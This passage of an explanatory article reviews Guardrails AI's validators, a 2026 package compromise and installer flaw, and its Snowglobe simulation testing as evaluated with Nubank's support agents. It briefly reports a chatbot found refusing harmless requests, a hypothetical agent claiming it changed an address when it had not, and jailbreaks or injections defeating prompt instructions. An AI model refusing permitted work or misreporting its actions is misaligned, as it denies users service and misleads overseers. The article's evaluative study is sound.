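A more useful measure is how much effort an attack takes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably. By that standard, a detector that eventually fails can still be worth having if it makes attacks slower or more expensive. *Detect Jailbreak* (2024), Guardrails AI's documentation for its detector, claims less than the announcement did. It warns that "no model is perfect" and recommends normal security and authorisation measures as well. Such measures can deny a chatbot access to other customers' records, so that it cannot reveal them even if it is jailbroken.

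Rajpal's best argument on this subject is for checking outputs. When Latent Space brought up companies that tell a chatbot in its prompt never to mention competitors, she replied that an injection could defeat the instruction and that the owner might not notice for a long time. An output check can look for the competitor's name without having to recognise the attack that produced it. But even this simple requirement is hard to check perfectly. The best competitor check in the Guardrails AI benchmark scored 0.67, perhaps because company names can be ordinary words or appear in unexpected forms.

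### Agents that set their own goals

Every check so far assumes that someone has decided what an acceptable output is. Rajpal told Latent Space that she wanted agents to have both limits that keep them safe and assurance that they are doing what the user wants. Fixed rules can provide some of the limits. For example, a rule against deleting a database table applies whatever the agent is trying to achieve. She hoped to provide the assurance by dividing an agent's work into smaller tasks and checking the output of each, with "more determinism" than "models checking each other". She had no finished design, and she did not know who should own the guardrails when one company's agent visits another company's website.

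In the panel discussion *Balancing Speed and Safety* (Thellier, Rajpal and Greene, 2024), Rajpal contrasted a recommendation system, which has the well-defined task of ranking a list, with Devin, an AI software engineer that takes an abstract request and changes a company's code. She said that what it means for Devin to do its job well is "ill defined". Most of the successful LLM deployments she had seen were narrow, and in many customer-support systems a person still approved each reply.

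Existing guardrail models are also a poor fit for agents. Mozilla.ai notes in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* that developers train most of them on an agent's inputs and outputs, not on the steps in between. Some of the open models it tested showed promise in detecting prompt injection but left critical gaps in checking function calls, the requests an agent uses to act on other software.

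Better training may close those gaps, but it would not supply the missing criteria. Suppose a developer asks an agent to make a shop's checkout page faster, and the agent stops recalculating delivery charges at each step. The code runs and the page loads faster. The change is acceptable only if customers still see the right price, but nobody wrote a test for that because nobody knew the agent would affect it. A second model could write the test, but it might overlook delivery charges for the same reason the agent did.

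## From a shared library of validators to testing with simulated users

Many applications need the same checks, so Rajpal's company, Guardrails AI, launched Guardrails Hub in February 2024 to share them (Guardrails AI, 2024). Developers could install validators from this free online catalogue and contribute their own. According to Guardrails AI's *Migrating to 0.4.0*, the Hub also kept the core package small, since developers could add only the checks they needed.

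Guardrails had about 20 validators in 2023, and Guardrails AI's *The Guardrails Hub* listed 65 in 2026. One accepts only text that is exactly two words long, and another rejects negative statements about a single company, Sky Electric. Others use trained models to look for bias or jailbreaks.

Guardrails AI raised $7.5 million in a 2024 seed round led by Zetta Venture Partners, according to AI Engineer's *Snowglobe*, a profile by the organisers of a conference series. The profile adds that the company reported 259,162 package downloads in one month in early 2026. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated builds install the same package repeatedly.

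### Two security problems and the end of the Hub

On 11 May 2026 an attacker published a malicious version of Guardrails, 0.10.1, on PyPI, the public index from which most Python developers install packages. Security researchers identified it within about two hours and PyPI quarantined the project, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-45758 Detail*. The release was part of a worm that stole credentials and used them to spread to other packages. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) lists several other victims of the worm.

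Guardrails AI found no evidence that user data had left through its own systems, but this is limited reassurance because the worm sent stolen data to outside servers. In its advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026), the company told anyone who had installed the release to replace every credential on the machine. It also announced that it would cancel all Hub and Snowglobe access keys on 13 May.

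A separate flaw affected installation from the Hub in versions up to 0.6.7. The installer downloaded a description of the validator and ran whatever script it named without proper checks. Anyone who could publish a malicious validator on the Hub could therefore run code on the computers of people who installed it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-347* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10.

The company then retired the Hub's private registry and a free service that ran some validators' models on its servers. Guardrails AI's *Migrating to 0.11.0* set the cutoff at 6 August 2026, but AI Engineer's *Guardrails AI*, checked on 28 August, gives 25 August. Developers now install validators from PyPI and run the models themselves. PyPI lists 65 validators, the same number as the Hub's catalogue.

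Guardrails AI's migration guide gives no reason for the change. The May attack is an unlikely reason, since the attacker used PyPI and the company then moved its validators there. The installation flaw is a more plausible reason, because ordinary packages don't need the Hub's installer, but the guide doesn't mention it.

### Why the company turned to simulation

The Hub made validators easy to install but left developers to decide which ones they needed. In its *Reliable AI Though Simulation Testing Webinar* (2025), Guardrails AI listed the three questions customers asked most: which guardrails they needed, how effective these were, and how to tell what was working. It said these questions led to Snowglobe, which lets developers test their real agent before release by running it against simulated users and simulated tool results.

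Guardrails AI's *Introducing Snowglobe* (14 August 2025) describes how most teams put together 50 to 100 test conversations by hand. This took a long time, and the conversations mostly covered cases where everything went well. An agent could pass all of them and still fail with real users.

Rajpal discussed the new product in a second interview with Latent Space. According to Summify's *Snowglobe*, a machine-written summary of that interview, she said users often did not know all the ways their products could fail. In one case, simulation showed that a chatbot was refusing harmless requests, a problem its developers had not made a priority. A toxicity validator would not have found this, since a polite refusal contains nothing toxic, and adding more safety checks might have made it worse.

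Snowglobe tests applications before release, so Rajpal's 2023 objection about rare inputs still applies, although each test takes much less work. If one conversation in a thousand triggers a failure, 250 independent simulations have a 22% chance (1 − 0.999<sup>250</sup>) of including it at least once. A developer can raise that chance by simulating unusual cases, but must first have some idea of which cases to simulate.

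### A simulated customer orders a card

Rajpal and Gupta (2026) showed how this works in *Simulation-Maxxing*, a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair. Aman Gupta is a machine-learning engineer at Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million customers, mostly in Brazil. Their example was an invented customer named Maria Souza, a designer who wants to order her first credit card and writes curt, one-line messages.

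Snowglobe starts with a description of the agent and its tools, which are the functions it uses to look up records or take actions. The developer can add past conversations or a prompt that narrows the test to certain situations. Models infer from this material what customers want from the agent, what data they would have, and how the tools depend on one another. A planning model then spreads the simulated conversations across different tasks and writing styles.

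Each persona gets a goal, a manner of speaking and some data. Maria, for example, has a fake address, a fake card and a plan for how these details should change during the conversation. She writes to the real agent, and each of her messages depends on its last reply. A recorded conversation can't adapt this way, so if a new version of the agent asks a question that the old one didn't, the recording contains no answer.

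When the agent tries to look up Maria's address, Snowglobe intercepts the request. The model playing Maria returns a result in the real tool's format, using her data and a set of rules about how the tools relate. There is no database, so these rules have to keep the results consistent. If the agent then changes her address at her request and looks it up again, the second lookup should return the new address. If the agent told her it had changed the address but hadn't, the second lookup should return the old one, which would expose the error.

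The conversation ends when it reaches a set limit, Maria gets what she wants, or her goal becomes impossible. LLM judges then score the conversation against the developer's criteria, such as whether the agent checked the address before sending a card. Rajpal recommended tuning these judges to agree with human reviewers.

Snowglobe does not test the real tools, so a simulated address lookup will succeed even if the bank's actual service is slow or rejects flat numbers. Keeping the simulated tools consistent with the real ones also takes work. At Nubank, most of the engineering effort went into connecting the two systems.

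### How well the simulations matched real conversations

The most detailed evidence on Snowglobe comes from Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*. Fourteen of the sixteen authors work at Nubank, and the other two are Rajpal and her co-founder Zayd Simjee. The team first studied four versions of Card Delivery, a Nubank support agent that had already served real customers. For each version, they compared 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones. They had set aside another 4,000 real conversations to configure the simulators.

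An LLM judge gave every conversation five pass-or-fail marks. These covered mistakes in reissuing cards, checks on what the customer had entered, checks on delivery data, and whether the agent's replies and solutions were concise. The table gives the average share of failures, so lower is better:

| Conversations | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Real customers | 40.8% | 43.7% | 36.3% | 29.7% |
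| Snowglobe | 33.1% | 55.6% | 33.8% | 30.3% |
| Simple-prompt simulator | 45.3% | 43.2% | 37.9% | 45.7% |

Snowglobe ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. Its scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the real ones, which Alcobaça and colleagues call high, but that covers only four versions. Snowglobe ordered five of the six possible pairs correctly, and a random ranking would do at least as well one time in six.

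The sizes of the differences were less reliable than the ranking. Version 2 failed 2.9 percentage points more often than version 1 with real customers, but 22.5 points more often in simulation. Version 3 improved on version 1 by 4.5 points with real customers but looked slightly worse in Snowglobe, so a team that relied on the simulation might have dropped it.

The study used the simple-prompt simulator to test whether Snowglobe's planning helps. One copy of a recent OpenAI model played the customer and another produced the tool results. Both received the same kinds of background information as Snowglobe, but not its detailed plans or consistency rules. The simple-prompt simulator ranked version 4 last, although that version did best with real customers, and the simulator's correlation with the real scores was −0.09. This suggests that the planning helps, but the evidence again comes from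 only four versions and one alternative simulator, which the study's own authors designed.

Snowglobe's simulated customers wrote much more than real ones. The median real customer wrote 19 words in three messages, while the median simulated customer wrote 111 words in six. About a quarter of real customers sent only one message, while about a quarter of simulated conversations stopped only because they reached the limit of eight customer messages. Maria's short messages are more like a real customer's than a typical simulated customer's. An agent that asks too many questions might do well with patient simulated customers but lose real ones.

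Seven Nubank specialists also tried to tell real conversations from simulated ones. They saw 50 of each from version 4, with the tool calls removed, and correctly identified 42 real and 35 simulated conversations, or 77 out of 100, compared with about 50 for guessing. In the talk, Gupta reported a different result from human experts: 80% of their labels "confirmed that sims give us usable data". The two results are compatible, because conversations can be useful for testing without being realistic enough to fool an expert.

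### Live tests with real customers

Nubank then used Snowglobe to develop Card Management, a successor to Card Delivery that handles more kinds of request. The team tested five versions with simulated users and measured how often each transferred a customer to a human unnecessarily. The first did so in 22.4% of conversations. The next three did worse, at 34.0%, 28.8% and 34.0%, and the fifth did best, at 16.0%.

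The clearest practical benefit of simulation is that it let Nubank reject three apparently bad revisions without trying them on customers. But nobody tested those revisions live, so it is unknown whether customers would have fared worse with them. The team had also used simulated conversations to revise the fifth version's prompt, so that version could have scored well partly because its prompt had become suited to Snowglobe's simulated customers.

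Nubank addressed that worry with a live A/B test, which assigns customers to one of two versions and compares the results. It used two measures. The self-service rate is the share of sessions that customers complete without asking for a human. For the transactional net promoter score, customers say in a survey after the conversation whether they would recommend the service. The score is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors, and ranges from −100 to 100.

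| Live comparison | Change in satisfaction score (95% interval) | Change in self-service, percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Card Management against Card Delivery | +36.69 (32.81 to 40.57) | +4.90 (4.08 to 5.71) |
| Card Management with a new model against its old one | −1.21 (−3.97 to 1.55) | +8.82 (7.95 to 9.69) |

The 36.69-point gain is large and comes from real customers. Alcobaça and colleagues attribute it to "simulation-guided iteration", but the test cannot establish that cause. Card Management differed from Card Delivery in its prompt, its design and the range of requests it could handle, and any of these might have pleased customers. A live comparison between the first and fifth versions of Card Management would have come closer to measuring what the simulated rounds added, though it still would not show how well the same engineers would have done without Snowglobe.

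*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, an earlier Nubank paper published in August 2026 with no authors from Rajpal's company, reports a similar number for a different comparison. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues found that Card Delivery's satisfaction score rose by 37 points over previous variants and its self-service rate by 29. They attribute the gains to a whole development process that included simulation as well as better prompts, tools and judges.

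The two gains do not fit together easily. Gupta and colleagues put the improved Card Delivery agent 10 points below human experts. If Card Management beat that agent by 36.69 points, it would be about 27 points above those experts. This is possible, and Gupta said in the talk that many of the bank's agents now exceed human quality. But the later test may have used an older version of Card Delivery or a different mix of customers. Alcobaça and colleagues do not specify which version.

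### Choosing an open-weight model

In the second live test, Nubank wanted to know whether an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, could replace GPT-5.2, the OpenAI model behind Card Management. The team varied the model, the amount of reasoning and the numerical precision of the model's weights. It tried 29 configurations, more than most companies would test on their customers, in over 16,000 simulated conversations.

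With reasoning turned on, the agent running on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super fetched the required company record in 94% of conversations, compared with 16% when it was off. Changing the numerical precision made no clear difference, so the bank could have chosen a cheaper format for that model.

No model was best at everything. Nubank chose Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B with reasoning turned on. In simulation, it failed to complete conversations properly 22.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.2, but it failed the check on retrieving information 35.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for GPT-5.2. The team revised the prompt to reduce these retrieval failures before the live test.

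With real customers, the new model raised self-service by 8.82 points, to the highest level Nubank had seen, and cut the slowest response times by a quarter. Satisfaction did not change significantly, although the interval in the table allows for a drop of almost four points. This test is easier to interpret than the first because the agent stayed largely the same. It shows that simulation led Nubank to a good model, but not necessarily the best of the 29, because Nubank did not test the others with real customers.

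A higher self-service rate also isn't always good for customers. An agent can raise the rate by making people less likely to ask for a human, even if their problems aren't solved. The fairly steady satisfaction score makes this less likely here, but only some customers answer the survey.

### Twenty times faster, or five

In their talk, Rajpal and Gupta said simulation lets a team release agents 20 times faster. The later paper, which they co-wrote, gives a ratio of 4.8. They gave no calculation for the higher figure in the talk, but Gupta said the time needed to find out whether a change works had fallen from a few weeks to less than a day, which would be roughly a factor of 20. Checking a change is only one stage of the work, and engineers still spend hours making each change and usually run a live test before release.

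The paper's ratio is based on calendar time. Ten versions of Card Delivery took 212 days, or 21.2 days each, and five versions of Card Management took 22 days, or 4.4 days each. This is better evidence because it covers more of the work, but it compares two different projects. Card Management started with Card Delivery's prompts and tools, and Nubank's engineers had already built one such agent, so they would probably have worked faster the second time even without simulation.
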